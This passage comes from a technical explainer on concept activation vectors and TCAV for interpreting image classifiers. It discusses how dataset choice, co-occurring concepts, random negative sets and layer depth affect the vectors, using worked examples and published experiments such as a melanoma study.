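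Other kinds of explanation changed with the dataset too. One method labels each neuron with the concept that activates it most. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two datasets, including one that was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Another method explains a class by the concepts that best predict it. For hockey arenas, it picked "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, and "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

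Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the CAVs disagree because the two datasets have different distributions, with dogs appearing in 12.0% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. That also leaves about 60 training pictures of dogs in ADE20k, compared with over 700 in Pascal, so the ADE20k vector for "dog" may just be noisy. Their other example, chairs, is weaker because the percentages are closer, at 16.7% and 13.5%. The main text doesn't give the similarity between CAVs from two halves of the *same* dataset, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is noise and how much is a real difference in what the pictures show.

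The two datasets also supplied different negative examples, so the concept images may not be the only cause of the disagreement. Nicolson and colleagues later found, using images of skin lesions, that changing only the negative set altered which CAVs resembled each other. Nearly perpendicular CAVs also don't necessarily lead to opposite conclusions about the network, because the sensitivity depends only on the part of the CAV along the gradient.

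An AUC around 90% doesn't guarantee that a CAV would still work if the dataset changed. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept images distributed similarly to the network's training data, and consider an explanation valid only for images like those used to produce it. For a scene classifier, this means taking chairs from photographs of rooms rather than from a furniture catalogue.

### Concepts that occur together

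Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled when it represents another concept besides the one it is labeled with. By their definition, the "red" CAV is entangled with "triangle" if images of triangles have higher projections onto it than images without triangles.

To study this, they built Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes. Each picture contains four objects. In the simple version, an object is red, green or blue, has one of four shapes, and is solid, spotted or striped. They made three variants and trained a small convolutional network on each:

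- In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture are equally likely.
- In the second, only triangles can be red, though triangles can also be green or blue.
- In the third, all red objects are triangles and all triangles are red.

They then trained 30 CAVs per concept, each with a different random set, and averaged the cosine similarities between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs. The average was not positive in the first variant and slightly positive in the second. In the third, CAVs for the two different concepts were almost as similar to each other as CAVs for the same concept were.

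The concept images changed along with the networks, so similar CAVs don't establish that the networks had come to merge the two concepts. The images for "red" contain four red objects, with shapes and textures that occur in the dataset. In the second variant, these objects are always triangles. In the third, the images for "red" and the images for "triangle" both show four red triangles, so the CAVs would have to agree whatever the network had learned. The experiment shows that entanglement follows from co-occurrence, but it can't separate how much is due to the images from how much is due to the network.

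Using the images alone, the simple model above also predicts another finding by Nicolson and colleagues. In the first variant, the CAVs for different colours had *negative* similarities, so "red" also meant "not green and not blue". They attribute this to the network, which could have learned that an object has only one colour. But the pictures for "red" also contain more red, less green and less blue than the random pictures. If the $k$ colours are equally common and have perpendicular directions of equal length, the difference of means gives a similarity of $-1/(k-1)$ between any two CAVs. That is $-0.5$ for three colours and $-0.2$ for six, and Nicolson and colleagues did find weaker negative similarities with six colours.

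Entanglement can distort the TCAV score. The class "striped triangles" depends on texture and shape, so colour should be irrelevant. In the first variant, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers, but in the second, "red" had a high score too. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle, presumably including many with no red striped triangle.

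They are probably right, but perfect accuracy doesn't prove it. In the second variant, anything red and striped is a striped triangle, so a network that raised its score slightly for red would still make no mistakes. Showing it a red striped square, which never occurs in that dataset, could reveal whether it does this. For real photographs, where nobody knows the right answer in advance, Nicolson and colleagues advise users to check the similarities between related concepts and to remember that a high score for one concept may be due to another that is associated with it.

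### Where the concept sits in the picture

A companion can also be a location, as in the flattened CAV for "stripes on the left" mentioned earlier. Nicolson and colleagues make this dependence on position visible with what they call spatial norms. They fold the CAV back into the layer's grid, so that each position $p$ has its own short vector $v_p$ with one entry per channel, and compute the length of each:

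$$S_p = \lVert v_p \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_c v_{p,c}^2} .$$

The result is a map with one number for each position in the picture. If $g_p$ is the gradient of the class score at position $p$, the conceptual sensitivity is the sum of the products $g_p \cdot v_p$ over all positions. Each product is at most $\lVert g_p \rVert S_p$ in absolute value, so a position whose spatial norm $S_p$ is near zero contributes almost nothing, whatever the picture shows there.

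On a 2 × 2 grid with two channels, a CAV might have the entries $(0.6, -0.6)$ at the top left, $(0.4, 0.2)$ at the top right, $(0.2, 0.2)$ at the bottom left and $(0, 0)$ at the bottom right. Its spatial norms are 0.85, 0.45, 0.28 and 0, so it depends mostly on the top left of the picture and ignores the bottom right. Averaging the entries at each position instead would be misleading, because the average is zero at the top left, the position with the most potential influence.

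In Elements, the researchers rendered concept images with the objects confined to one side. They couldn't move the objects in ImageNet pictures, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges of striped ones. In both cases, the spatial norms were high roughly where the concept was. When the concept could appear anywhere, the norms averaged over many CAVs were even across the grid, but a single CAV for "striped" had an uneven map whose pattern changed with the random set. It is therefore best to average the maps over several runs. Any pattern that remains must come from something the runs share, such as the concept images or the network.

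Sometimes the user wants a location-bound CAV. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements that includes classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the CAVs for "striped" and "striped left" both had high TCAV scores, while the score for "striped right" often did not differ significantly from that of random CAVs. Comparing two such CAVs can show whether a network treats a concept differently depending on its position. The researchers also found a smaller difference of this kind in a vision transformer, for which spatial norms aren't available.

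A user who doesn't want position to matter can flip the concept images at random. In the skin-lesion study, the CAV for "dark borders" had high spatial norms only along the top of the picture, at least in the earlier layers. The researchers suspected that the concept images had dark borders mainly at the top, so they retrained the CAV with random horizontal and vertical flips. The classifier's accuracy rose and more layers had a significant TCAV score, but the spatial norms hardly changed.

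Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the original images were biased and that the network itself encodes dark borders asymmetrically. The second conclusion is more convincing, because the top-heavy pattern persisted after flipping, which makes top and bottom equally common. With only 70 pictures per concept, the extra variety from flipping might have raised accuracy even if the images were unbiased. Flipping is unsuitable for concepts that depend on direction, such as "facing left" or a written word.

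### What better images can and cannot cure

Better images can correct the frequencies $p_j$ and $q_j$ in the simple model. This includes problems such as the road beside the hedge, the anemone's fish, stripes that are always on the left, and chance imbalances in a small sample. One remedy is to find or make images that show the concept without the feature that usually accompanies it. Another is to include that feature in the random set as often as it appears in the concept set.

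Choosing better images can't change the network's directions $u_j$. If its directions for "red" and "triangle" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, then even a flawless concept set, in which redness is the only difference, gives a CAV with a similarity of 0.8 to "triangle". This can happen when two things always occurred together in training and the network never had to distinguish them. The CAV then describes the network fairly, but "red triangle" would be a better label for it. More images also won't help if the layer has no direction for the concept, as seemed to be the case for the way objects faced in the traffic scenes.

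The user can find out which kind of fault she has by breaking the association in the images and checking whether the CAV changes. In the second variant of Elements, she would render red squares and red circles, add them to the concept set, and retrain the CAV. If non-red triangles still had unusually high projections onto the new CAV, the association would be in the network. However, the network was not trained on any red squares, so its activations for them may be unusual. Using such images also goes against the advice to stay close to the training data, so they are more useful for diagnosing a CAV than for building the final one.

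The concept may also be a poor choice. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers for the Broden concepts on the features of a ResNet-18 and found the concepts much harder to learn than the scene classes they are meant to explain. For example, one explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, each of which was harder to learn than "bathroom". The comparison somewhat favours the scenes, because the features for the concepts came from a network trained on ImageNet, while the scene network was trained on the scene classes themselves. But if a network recognises bathrooms more easily than toilets, a classifier trained on pictures of toilets can succeed by detecting bathrooms, and preventing that would take many pictures of toilets outside bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn.

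## Which images should serve as the random set?

The random images shape the CAV as much as the concept images do, because a CAV for "striped" always represents the difference between striped images and the images in the random set. Captum treats the two sets alike, and its tutorial loads the random images as "random concepts" with the same function that loads "striped".

In the simple model of the previous section, each feature $j$ enters the vector with weight $p_j - q_j$, where $p_j$ and $q_j$ are its frequencies among the concept images and the random images. A feature cancels out when it is equally common in both sets, so the choice of random set determines which features cancel.

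### What the vector means under each choice

The random images are usually drawn at random from the network's training set. Wenkmann and Garreau specify a uniform draw. The CAV then points from the average training image towards the average striped image, and features typical of the training images cancel if they are equally typical of the concept images.

*Concept Activation Vectors* also allows the random set to be any inputs that lack the concept, or pure noise. One of its experiments contrasts "blue" with random noise in a network trained on small photographs. Noise has no objects, edges or smooth surfaces, so a classifier can use any of these to recognise the "blue" pictures. Another experiment contrasts high-frequency waves with noise, and a classifier could succeed there by detecting waves of any frequency. Noise is fine for the paper's purpose, which is to check formulas that predict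 a classifier's accuracy, but it is a poor reference for a vector that someone wants to interpret.

If the dataset has labels, the user can take images labelled as lacking the concept. This often matters less than one might expect. Let $\pi$ be the share of training pictures that show the concept, and let $\mu_{\text{with}}$ and $\mu_{\text{without}}$ be the mean activations of the pictures with and without it. A random draw has the mean $\pi \mu_{\text{with}} + (1-\pi)\mu_{\text{without}}$, so

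$$\mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{random}} = (1 - \pi)\,(\mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}) .$$

The two differences have the same direction and differ only in length, but only if the concept images are typical of all pictures with the concept and the "without" images are typical of all pictures without it. In the melanoma experiment described below, the "absent" images were not typical of all pictures without the concept, and the choice mattered a great deal.

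The strictest contrast uses the same images with the concept removed, as in the paired traffic scenes mentioned earlier. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for concept vectors in language models, creates negative examples for some of its concepts by deleting or replacing the words that signal the concept in the positive passages. The two sets then have the same topics and nearly the same vocabulary, so $p_j = q_j$ for almost everything except the concept. According to *PoolBench*, this entirely eliminates confounds of vocabulary and topic. However, the edit itself can be a confound. If a user erases the stripes from photographs with an editing tool, only the negative images are retouched, and the classifier may detect the retouching. Retouching an unrelated part of each positive image would help balance this.

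Lee and colleagues describe work that does without a random set and averages the activations of the concept images alone, so that the choice of random images cannot affect the result. I would not count this as avoiding the choice, because it amounts to a contrast with an odd reference, an imaginary picture whose activations are all zero. Whatever striped pictures have in common with ordinary pictures therefore stays in the vector. Many layers also end with a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. In such a layer, no average has a negative entry, so two CAVs built this way can never have a negative cosine similarity, even if the concepts exclude each other.

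### Rival concepts as the random set

Kim and colleagues call a CAV "relative" when its negative images show other named concepts. If the concept is brown hair and the negative images show black hair, whatever the two have in common cancels out, and projecting a picture onto the vector measures which hair colour it resembles more. With three textures, the negative set for each combines the images of the other two, so the negative set for "striped" contains the dotted and meshed images. They used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including those on zebras and on signs of diabetic eye disease.

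If the three sets are equally large, the difference of means for "striped" is

$$v_{\text{striped}} = \mu_{\text{striped}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_{\text{dotted}} + \mu_{\text{meshed}}\right).$$

This solves the problem of the close-ups from the previous section. If all three sets consist of close-ups of surfaces, "close-up" drops out.

A relative CAV cannot show whether a texture matters at all. The three vectors defined this way add up to zero, so the three sensitivities for any picture do too. Suppose that, measured against ordinary photographs, the sensitivities of the zebra score are 3 for "striped", 2 for "meshed" and 1 for "dotted". Subtracting the average of the other two from each gives relative sensitivities of 1.5, 0 and $-1.5$. A zebra picture with these numbers would lower the relative TCAV score for "dotted", even though a step from ordinary photographs towards dotted ones raises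 its zebra score. With trained classifiers the sum is not exactly zero, but a low score still means only that the sensitivity for a texture is lower than for the others, not that the texture is unimportant or harmful.

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) uses only relative vectors, which separate one concept from another, because a straight boundary is more likely to exist between two well-defined concepts than between a concept and everything else. The concepts are the ten handwritten digits, in a small network trained to recognise them, and Walker interprets each vector as the change that turns one digit into another. This means "0" has no single vector. The vector from 7 to 0 resembled the vector from 9 to 0, but not the one from 6 to 0. Walker built these vectors with a different method from ordinary CAVs, using pairs of neighbouring activations on either side of the boundary. Ordinary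 CAVs for the same digits varied less.

Two CAVs with the same negative set can resemble each other just because they share it. If three groups of images have mean activations that are equally far apart, the means form an equilateral triangle. Two difference vectors that both start or both end at the same mean are then 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5.

Papers from 2026 routinely use rival concepts as negatives. For example, *ConEx* builds the CAV for "yellow beak" using image segments that show other concepts on its list as the negatives. All the segments have been cropped the same way, so traces of the cropping tend to cancel, which would not happen with random photographs. However, each vector then depends on the list, and adding concepts changes every vector. If the list contains many kinds of beak, part of "beak" cancels and mostly "yellow" remains.

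*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a study of language models, uses both kinds of reference. For 500 concrete nouns such as "Trumpets", it subtracts the average activation for 50 baseline words, including "Jackets" and "Gondolas". For 500 abstract concepts, it contrasts 20 sentences that illustrate the concept with 20 that illustrate a contrasting one. One of these vectors is named "deterministic vs probabilistic algorithms". Naming both sides is a good practice for images too, since "striped vs dotted and meshed" is a more accurate label than "striped".

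### Random images that contain the concept

A random draw will usually include some pictures of the concept. If 1% of the training pictures show stripes, a random set of 120 has a 70% chance of containing at least one. If 5% do, the chance is over 99%.

The damage depends on the classifier. Take the six-picture example again, with concept images at $(3,2)$, $(4,2)$ and $(4,3)$ and random images at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Suppose that the draw had produced a picture of a striped deckchair at $(3,1)$ in place of the one at $(1,1)$. The earlier classifier put a picture with these activations on the concept side, but now it carries the label "random". The results change as follows:

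| | Clean random set | With the deckchair | Change in angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin CAV | $(0.894,\ 0.447)$ | $(0,\ 1)$ | 63 degrees |
| Difference of means, length one | $(0.874,\ 0.486)$ | $(0.814,\ 0.581)$ | 6 degrees |

The maximum-margin classifier still separates the six pictures perfectly, but it has to use the second activation, because nothing else distinguishes the deckchair from the striped pictures. With the gradient $(0.5, -0.2)$ from before, this one stray picture reverses the sign of the sensitivity, from 0.36 to $-0.2$. For the difference of means, the sensitivity only falls from 0.34 to 0.29, because the deckchair is one of three pictures in an average. In a real layer with 120 random images, one picture has less influence, but the mechanism is the same, because a high-dimensional layer nearly always allows the classifier to separate the mislabelled pictures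 too. A stronger penalty reduces the problem by letting the classifier misclassify some training pictures.

Contamination also weakens the concept relative to other things that appear with it in the concept images. If the concept appears in 60% of the random images, as "sky" or "person" might in some datasets, its weight in the simple model is at most $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, which was the weight of the grass in the earlier example.

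A user can look for random images that contain the concept by sorting the set by projection onto the CAV and inspecting the top of the list. Removing pictures after looking at them is better than removing everything above a threshold. A threshold would also discard unstriped pictures with grass in them, which help cancel out the grass in the concept images. Removing the few real cases of a rare concept hardly changes what the vector means, but if the concept is common, the user is in effect switching to an "absent" set and should say so.

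### Images from different sources

When the concept images come from one collection and the random images from another, the classifier can separate the collections. Skin photographs from two hospitals may differ in contrast and brightness, and pictures from a search engine may differ from the training pictures in sharpness or framing. A trait that distinguishes the concept collection is present in every concept image and in no random image, so in the simple model it has a weight of 1, the same as the concept. If the source's direction is perpendicular to the concept's and equally long, the CAV is 45 degrees away from the concept's direction, and if it is perpendicular and twice as long, the angle is 63 degrees.

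Held-out accuracy gives no warning, because the held-out images come from the same two collections. The mismatch can only raise it.

To test directly whether the source of the images affects the "striped" CAV, the user can draw ordinary pictures without stripes from both collections, train a classifier to tell the collections apart, and compute the cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the CAV. A high similarity means that the CAV partly represents the source. I know of no published threshold, but the similarity between the source vector and a few random CAVs would give some idea of what to expect by chance.

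Taking both sets from the same collection avoids this problem. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) notes that the easiest place to find concept images is usually the validation set, the pictures from the same dataset that were held back during training. For "red", one could take the 100 validation pictures with the strongest red channel. The paper adds that each class should contribute the same number of pictures to each concept. Otherwise the reddest pictures might be mostly fire engines, and a classifier could separate them from random ones by detecting vehicles. For its ImageNet experiments, however, the paper followed Kim and colleagues in using Broden textures, along with noisy patches of colour.

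*PoolBench* takes a different precaution. For concepts without paired passages, it draws positives and negatives from separate collections that cover different domains, to stop the classifier from using the domain as a stand-in for the concept. This makes sense only if each side mixes many domains. If all the positives came from one domain and all the negatives from another, the domain would predict the label perfectly. For its sentiment concept, *PoolBench* takes both sides from the same collection of film reviews, which is simpler and safer.

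### Uneven set sizes

Random images are easy to collect, so a user can gather far more of them than concept images. *α-TCAV* regards equal sizes as the natural choice and notes that accuracy is misleading when the sizes are very unequal. With 50 concept images and 950 random ones, a classifier that always answers "not striped" is 95% accurate. Relative CAVs inherently have a mild form of this problem. With 50 images for each of three textures, the negative set for "striped" has 100 images, and always answering "not striped" is 67% accurate. Averaging the accuracy on the concept images and the accuracy on the random images removes the effect, because a constant answer then scores 50%.

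Whether the direction changes too depends on the estimator. For the difference of means, extra random images only make the average of the random images more precise. *Concept Activation Vectors* also analyses FastCAV, which subtracts the mean of all the images from the mean of the concept images. With $n_R$ random and $n_C$ concept images, the result is the difference of means multiplied by $n_R/(n_R + n_C)$, so uneven sizes change its length but not its direction.

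A trained classifier behaves differently. With the hinge loss and a strong penalty, the CAV is the difference of means when the two sets are the same size. The best intercept gives the concept images and the random images equal total weight, so if there are many more random images, most of them get zero weight, and those with the highest scores keep theirs. With 50 concept images and 950 random ones, the CAV points from the average of the 50 random images that the classifier scores as most like the concept to the average concept image. Those 50 are the most likely to contain stripes, so a large random set can make contamination worse. Balanced class weights restore the difference of means over all 950 random images. A later section covers how many random images to use.

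### The melanoma experiment

In their skin-lesion study, Nicolson and colleagues also compared CAVs that differed only in the negative set. The melanoma network was a ResNet-50 with an AUC of 0.91 on validation images. The concept images came from a dataset in which experts had labelled medical features, such as whether a lesion's vascular structures (visible blood vessels) were regular, irregular or absent. The researchers used 70 images per concept and drew the random negatives 30 times, which gave 30 CAVs for each concept.

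With random images as negatives, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate, and the lower end of that range is no better than guessing. The researchers then replaced the random images with images labeled "absent" for the relevant feature, and accuracy rose to 60–75%. This looked like an improvement, though it was still well below the 80–90% for simple concepts such as rulers and dark corners.

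Nicolson and colleagues then compared the CAVs with each other. Regular and irregular vascular structures are opposites, so their CAVs should point in opposite directions, or at least be less alike than unrelated pairs. With the "absent" negatives, opposed concepts often had the most similar CAVs. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 to the CAV for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity to all the others. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the regular and irregular CAVs were alike because they shared a negative set.

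A small model shows why that would happen. Suppose that a layer outputs two numbers, one for how much vascular structure is visible and one for how regular it is. Let the mean activations be $(1, 0.5)$ for regular structures, $(1, -0.5)$ for irregular ones and $(0, 0)$ for lesions with none. If a quarter of all lesions are regular, a quarter irregular and half have none, the average lesion is at $(0.5, 0)$. The same concept images then give these differences of means:

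| Negative set | "Regular" vector | "Irregular" vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | $(1,\ 0.5)$ | $(1,\ -0.5)$ | 0.6 |
| Random | $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ | $(0.5,\ -0.5)$ | 0 |
| The opposed concept | $(0,\ 1)$ | $(0,\ -1)$ | $-1$ |

When the negative examples are "absent" lesions, both vectors mostly represent the presence of vascular structures. A random set includes lesions with the opposite kind of structure, so regularity gets more weight. Random negatives also affect all concepts equally, while only concepts that describe the same feature share an "absent" set, which would explain why only the opposed pairs stood out.

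The model also shows how accuracy can rise while the vector gets worse. With the "absent" set, a classifier that detects vascular structures of any kind can be 100% accurate without using regularity at all. With the random set, a quarter of the negatives are regular, so even a perfect detector of regular structures would misclassify them and could not exceed 87.5% accuracy with sets of equal size. The two accuracies are for different tasks, and the easier task is further from what the label "regular vascular structures" suggests. Comparing accuracies makes sense when the sets stay the same and something else changes, such as the layer, but not for choosing the sets themselves.

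The problem wasn't visible in the TCAV scores either. They were similar for both negative sets and mostly consistent across layers, and irregular features raised the score for "malignant", as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores, because the classifiers were too inaccurate with random negatives and the vectors did not represent their labels with "absent" negatives.

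I think they are right to distrust the labels, although 0.11 is weak evidence. It corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, so the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. The argument therefore depends on the ranking of the pairs and on its disappearance with the other negatives. One could also argue that the "absent" vectors are accurate under a longer name, "regular vascular structures rather than none". But a user who wants to know whether *irregularity* affects the network's output needs a contrast between irregular and regular, which is a relative CAV.

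### How far the choice can shift the result

*Concept Activation Vectors* calls the distribution of the non-concept images "rather arbitrary" and says that earlier work had largely overlooked it. That is roughly fair, though Martin (2019) had already treated the selection of the negative class as needing a best practice in a Cambridge master's thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning*. When the CAV is a difference of means, it clearly depends on the non-concept images, since someone can make it equal a chosen vector $w$ by finding non-concept activations whose mean is the concept mean minus $w$.

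The paper illustrates the danger with an attack on a ResNet-18 that classifies small photographs. The attacker chooses an unwanted sign for the sensitivities of each of three classes, and an optimiser searches for a CAV that gives the unwanted sign to as few pictures as possible. Histograms for two different choices of signs show that the attacker could push the classes' sensitivities in different directions, and so move their TCAV scores towards 0 or 1, without changing the network.

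This attack is a worst case, and it shows less than the argument about the means might suggest. It manipulates the vector in activation space and does not produce a set of real images that would lead to that vector. The objective also has no term to keep the vector separating concept images from other images, so the manipulated CAV might fail an ordinary accuracy check. Histograms for one layer don't measure how much scores vary between random sets that an honest user might choose. The melanoma experiment is better evidence of that variation, since both of its negative sets were reasonable choices.

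Attacks can also work through the concept images. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2023) describes small changes to them that can make polka dots appear important for zebras, or stripes unimportant. Readers might catch this if the concept images are published. The random set is easier to abuse because papers often give few details about it. Nicolson and colleagues modelled their experiment on an earlier study of skin cancer, but could not tell from the paper what that study had used as its negative sets.

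Anyone who publishes a CAV should describe the random set as fully as the concept set. The description should give the collection the images came from, the rule for drawing them, any images removed and why, and the size of the set. Ideally, the files themselves should be included. It also helps to repeat the analysis with a second kind of random set, for instance once with training images and once with images of rival concepts. The usual repeated runs all draw from the same pool, so they cannot show how much the conclusion depends on it.

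## From which layer should the activations be taken?

A CAV is specific to the layer whose activations the user collected. The user can't add it to another layer's activations, and no single "striped" vector covers the whole network. Users usually choose a deep layer. Delzer and Bender give the penultimate layer as an example because deep layers often separate high-level concepts, but they add that shallower layers may represent some concepts better.

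### What changes with depth

PyTorch divides ResNet-50 into four stages, layer1 to layer4, and numbers the blocks within each stage from zero, so layer4.2 is the last of the three blocks in the last stage. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the stages have the following outputs:

| Stage | Grid | Pixels between positions | Channels | Size when flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer1 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 256 | 802,816 |
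| layer2 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 512 | 401,408 |
| layer3 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 1,024 | 200,704 |
| layer4 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 2,048 | 100,352 |

The flattened activations halve in size from each stage to the next, while the pooled activations, which have one number per channel, double in size. Even the smallest of these sizes, 256, exceeds the 161 training pictures in the Captum example, so accuracy on the training pictures is uninformative at any depth. The grid also gets coarser, with each position corresponding to a patch 8 pixels wide in layer2 and 32 pixels wide in layer4, so the activations keep fine differences in location only if the channels encode them.

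The other thing that changes is how much of the network remains above the cut. After layer4, ResNet-50 only averages each channel over the grid and applies one linear layer. If $u_k$ holds the weights of class $k$, $c_k$ is a constant and $a_p$ holds the channel values at position $p$, the class score is

$$u_k \cdot \left( \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} a_p \right) + c_k .$$

At the last convolutional layer, the gradient at every position is $u_k / P$ for every picture. The conceptual sensitivity is therefore the same for all pictures, and the TCAV score of a single CAV can only be 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave out this layer for that reason. The sensitivity still measures how far the class weights point along the CAV, but counting pictures adds no information. Nine more blocks follow layer2, and the gradient there differs from picture to picture. That gradient describes the effect of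 only a tiny step, because a larger step may switch units in later layers on or off.

### How accuracy changes with depth

Kim and colleagues plotted the held-out accuracy of their classifiers at each layer, presumably for GoogLeNet, the only one of their two networks in which they trained CAVs at every layer. Classifiers for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and other complex concepts became more accurate in higher layers. They took this to confirm earlier findings that low layers detect simple features such as edges and higher layers combine them. They also treated the accuracies as a rough lower bound on where the network learns each concept. Low accuracy doesn't prove that a layer lacks a concept, since the layer may represent it in a form that no flat boundary can capture.

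Later results mostly agree. In the small convolutional network that Nicolson and colleagues trained on Elements, classifiers detected colours easily in every layer but were less accurate on shapes and textures in an early one. In ResNet-50, accuracy also tended to rise towards the output. In the melanoma network, however, accuracy for "dark corners" and "dark borders" fell in later layers, and the spatial norms of the CAVs became less distinct. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the fall to the spatial nature of these concepts, which is consistent with the coarser spatial grid in later layers. A user interested in a border or a watermark may therefore do better with an earlier layer than one interested in zebras.

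In transformers, concepts may stop becoming easier to separate about halfway through the network. A vision transformer represents each patch of the picture with its own activation vector, called a token. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored tokens by their dot product with a concept vector. They set a cut-off that only 2% of tokens from pictures without the concept exceeded, then measured the share of tokens showing the concept that exceeded it. On photographs labelled with surface materials, this share grew with depth and levelled off in the middle layers, averaging only about 40% at its peak. They also cite studies in which concepts became less separable again in the final layers, as the network specialised in its task. The probes on traffic scenes also began to detect objects in the middle layers. The rule that deeper layers are better therefore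 works fairly well for objects in convolutional classifiers but poorly elsewhere.

### Can CAVs in two layers mean the same thing?

If accuracy is high in several layers, one might expect their CAVs to be interchangeable. Nicolson and colleagues made this idea precise. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations of an earlier layer into those of a later one, let $u$ be a CAV in the earlier layer and $v$ a CAV in the later one. The two are consistent if, for the activations $a$ of every input,

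$$f(a + u) = f(a) + v .$$

Adding $u$ in the earlier layer then has the same effect on the rest of the network as adding $v$ in the later layer.

Nicolson and colleagues prove that this can happen only if $f$ has the form

$$f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b ,$$

where $M$ is a matrix, $b$ is a constant vector, and $g$ is periodic with period $u$, meaning that $g(a+u) = g(a)$ everywhere. They require $M$ to be non-zero. Strictly, $Mu$ has to be non-zero, because $v = Mu$.

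They prove this by differentiating the definition and integrating again, but a shorter argument works too. If $f$ has this form, a step along $u$ leaves $g$ unchanged and adds $Mu$. Conversely, if $u$ and $v$ are consistent, then for any matrix $M$ with $Mu = v$, a step along $u$ adds $v$ to both $f(a)$ and $Ma$. The difference $f(a) - Ma$ therefore doesn't change, so it is periodic.

A purely linear $f$ meets the condition, with a constant as its periodic part. But real networks contain nonlinear steps such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding $u = 1$ to a single activation raises the ReLU's output by 1 if the activation is 2, by 0.5 if it is $-0.5$, and not at all if it is $-3$, so no single $v$ fits all three cases. A network could in principle learn a function that repeats along the CAV, but Nicolson and colleagues consider this unlikely.

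The definition is strict because it must hold for every picture. It also concerns full steps, whereas the conceptual sensitivity concerns tiny ones. For a tiny step along $u$ in the earlier layer, each picture has a matching vector $J(a)u$ in the later layer, where $J(a)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at that picture. By the chain rule, the sensitivity to $u$ in the earlier layer equals the sensitivity to $J(a)u$ in the later one. But $J(a)u$ varies from picture to picture, and a CAV is one vector for all of them.

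That is enough to change a TCAV score. Suppose that only a ReLU separates the two layers, that both have the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$, and that the class score has the gradient $(1, -1)$ after the ReLU. The sensitivity after the ReLU is then $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$ for every picture. Before the ReLU, some pictures have a negative second activation. A small change in that activation doesn't affect the ReLU's output, so their sensitivity is 0.6. If half the pictures in the class are like this, the TCAV score is 0.5 before the ReLU and 0 after it.

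### How inconsistent real CAVs are

The theorem doesn't say how large the mismatch is in practice. Nicolson and colleagues measured it with the consistency error,

$$\lVert f(a + u) - (f(a) + v) \rVert ,$$

after scaling each vector to about 1% of the average length of the activations in its layer, so that the shifted activations would remain realistic. The main example is "striped" near the end of ResNet-50. They trained $u$ in the usual way and compared several choices of $v$:

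- an ordinary CAV for "striped" in the later layer
- a vector adjusted by gradient descent to make the error as small as possible, which serves as a lower bound
- the vector $f(u)$, which would give no error if $f$ preserved addition
- a random CAV and a random direction, which serve as an intuitive upper bound.

The ordinary CAV had a larger error than the optimised vector and a smaller one than the random vectors. Even the optimised vector's error was above zero. The optimisation ended at nearly the same error from different starting points, so Nicolson and colleagues infer that it probably reached the global minimum. This is expected because the average error is a convex function of $v$, so any local minimum is global. Changing the length of $v$ while keeping $u$ fixed did not substantially reduce the minimum error.

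Given the theorem, we would expect the optimised vector to have a non-zero error. The ordinary CAV's error is more informative. It is lower than a random vector's but higher than the optimised vector's, so CAVs for "striped" in different layers have something in common but are not the best match for each other. Some of the gap between the ordinary and optimised vectors may be noise, because the CAVs in the two layers were built with different sets of random images.

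Nicolson and colleagues speculate that different layers represent different components of the same concept. To illustrate this, they generated images whose activations had the largest possible dot product with a CAV. For "car", the images from earlier layers consisted of box-like shapes, and those from later layers contained recognisable parts of cars. These images offer some support for the idea, but units in early layers respond to small parts of the picture, so almost any vector there would probably produce simple shapes.

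### When layers contradict each other

Kim and colleagues had already found that TCAV scores vary with depth. In GoogLeNet, "striped" influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, while the influence of a concept for race on "ping-pong ball" grew in layers closer to the output. They interpreted such patterns as information about the network. The consistency results complicate this interpretation, because both the concept vector and the part of the network above it change from layer to layer.

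In Elements, the TCAV score for the concept "cross" and the class "solid red squares" indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Held-out accuracy for shapes was above 93% in every layer analysed, although Nicolson and colleagues had dropped an early layer because some of its classifiers fell below 90%. The negative result is more plausible, since a cross takes up one of the four places in the picture where a solid red square could be. Someone studying a network trained on photographs would have no such argument for choosing between the layers.

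In a milder example, from ResNet-50, accuracy for "striped" was above 96% in all the layers tested. At layer4.1, "striped" appeared to raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", but in earlier layers the classes did not appear sensitive to it. In the melanoma network, the concept "ruler" had a positive influence at layer3.4 and a negative one at layer4.2, although the accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. This contradiction is weaker than it looks because each CAV can score only 0 or 1 at layer4.2, which Nicolson and colleagues excluded for ImageNet.

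To find out how common such disagreement is, they defined a layer consistency score. For one concept and one class, take the $L$ layers with a statistically significant TCAV score and let $m$ be the number of them in which the score lies above the baseline, which is the average TCAV score of random CAVs in that layer and usually close to 0.5. The layer consistency score is then

$$\left| \, 2 \left( \frac{m}{L} - 0.5 \right) \right| .$$

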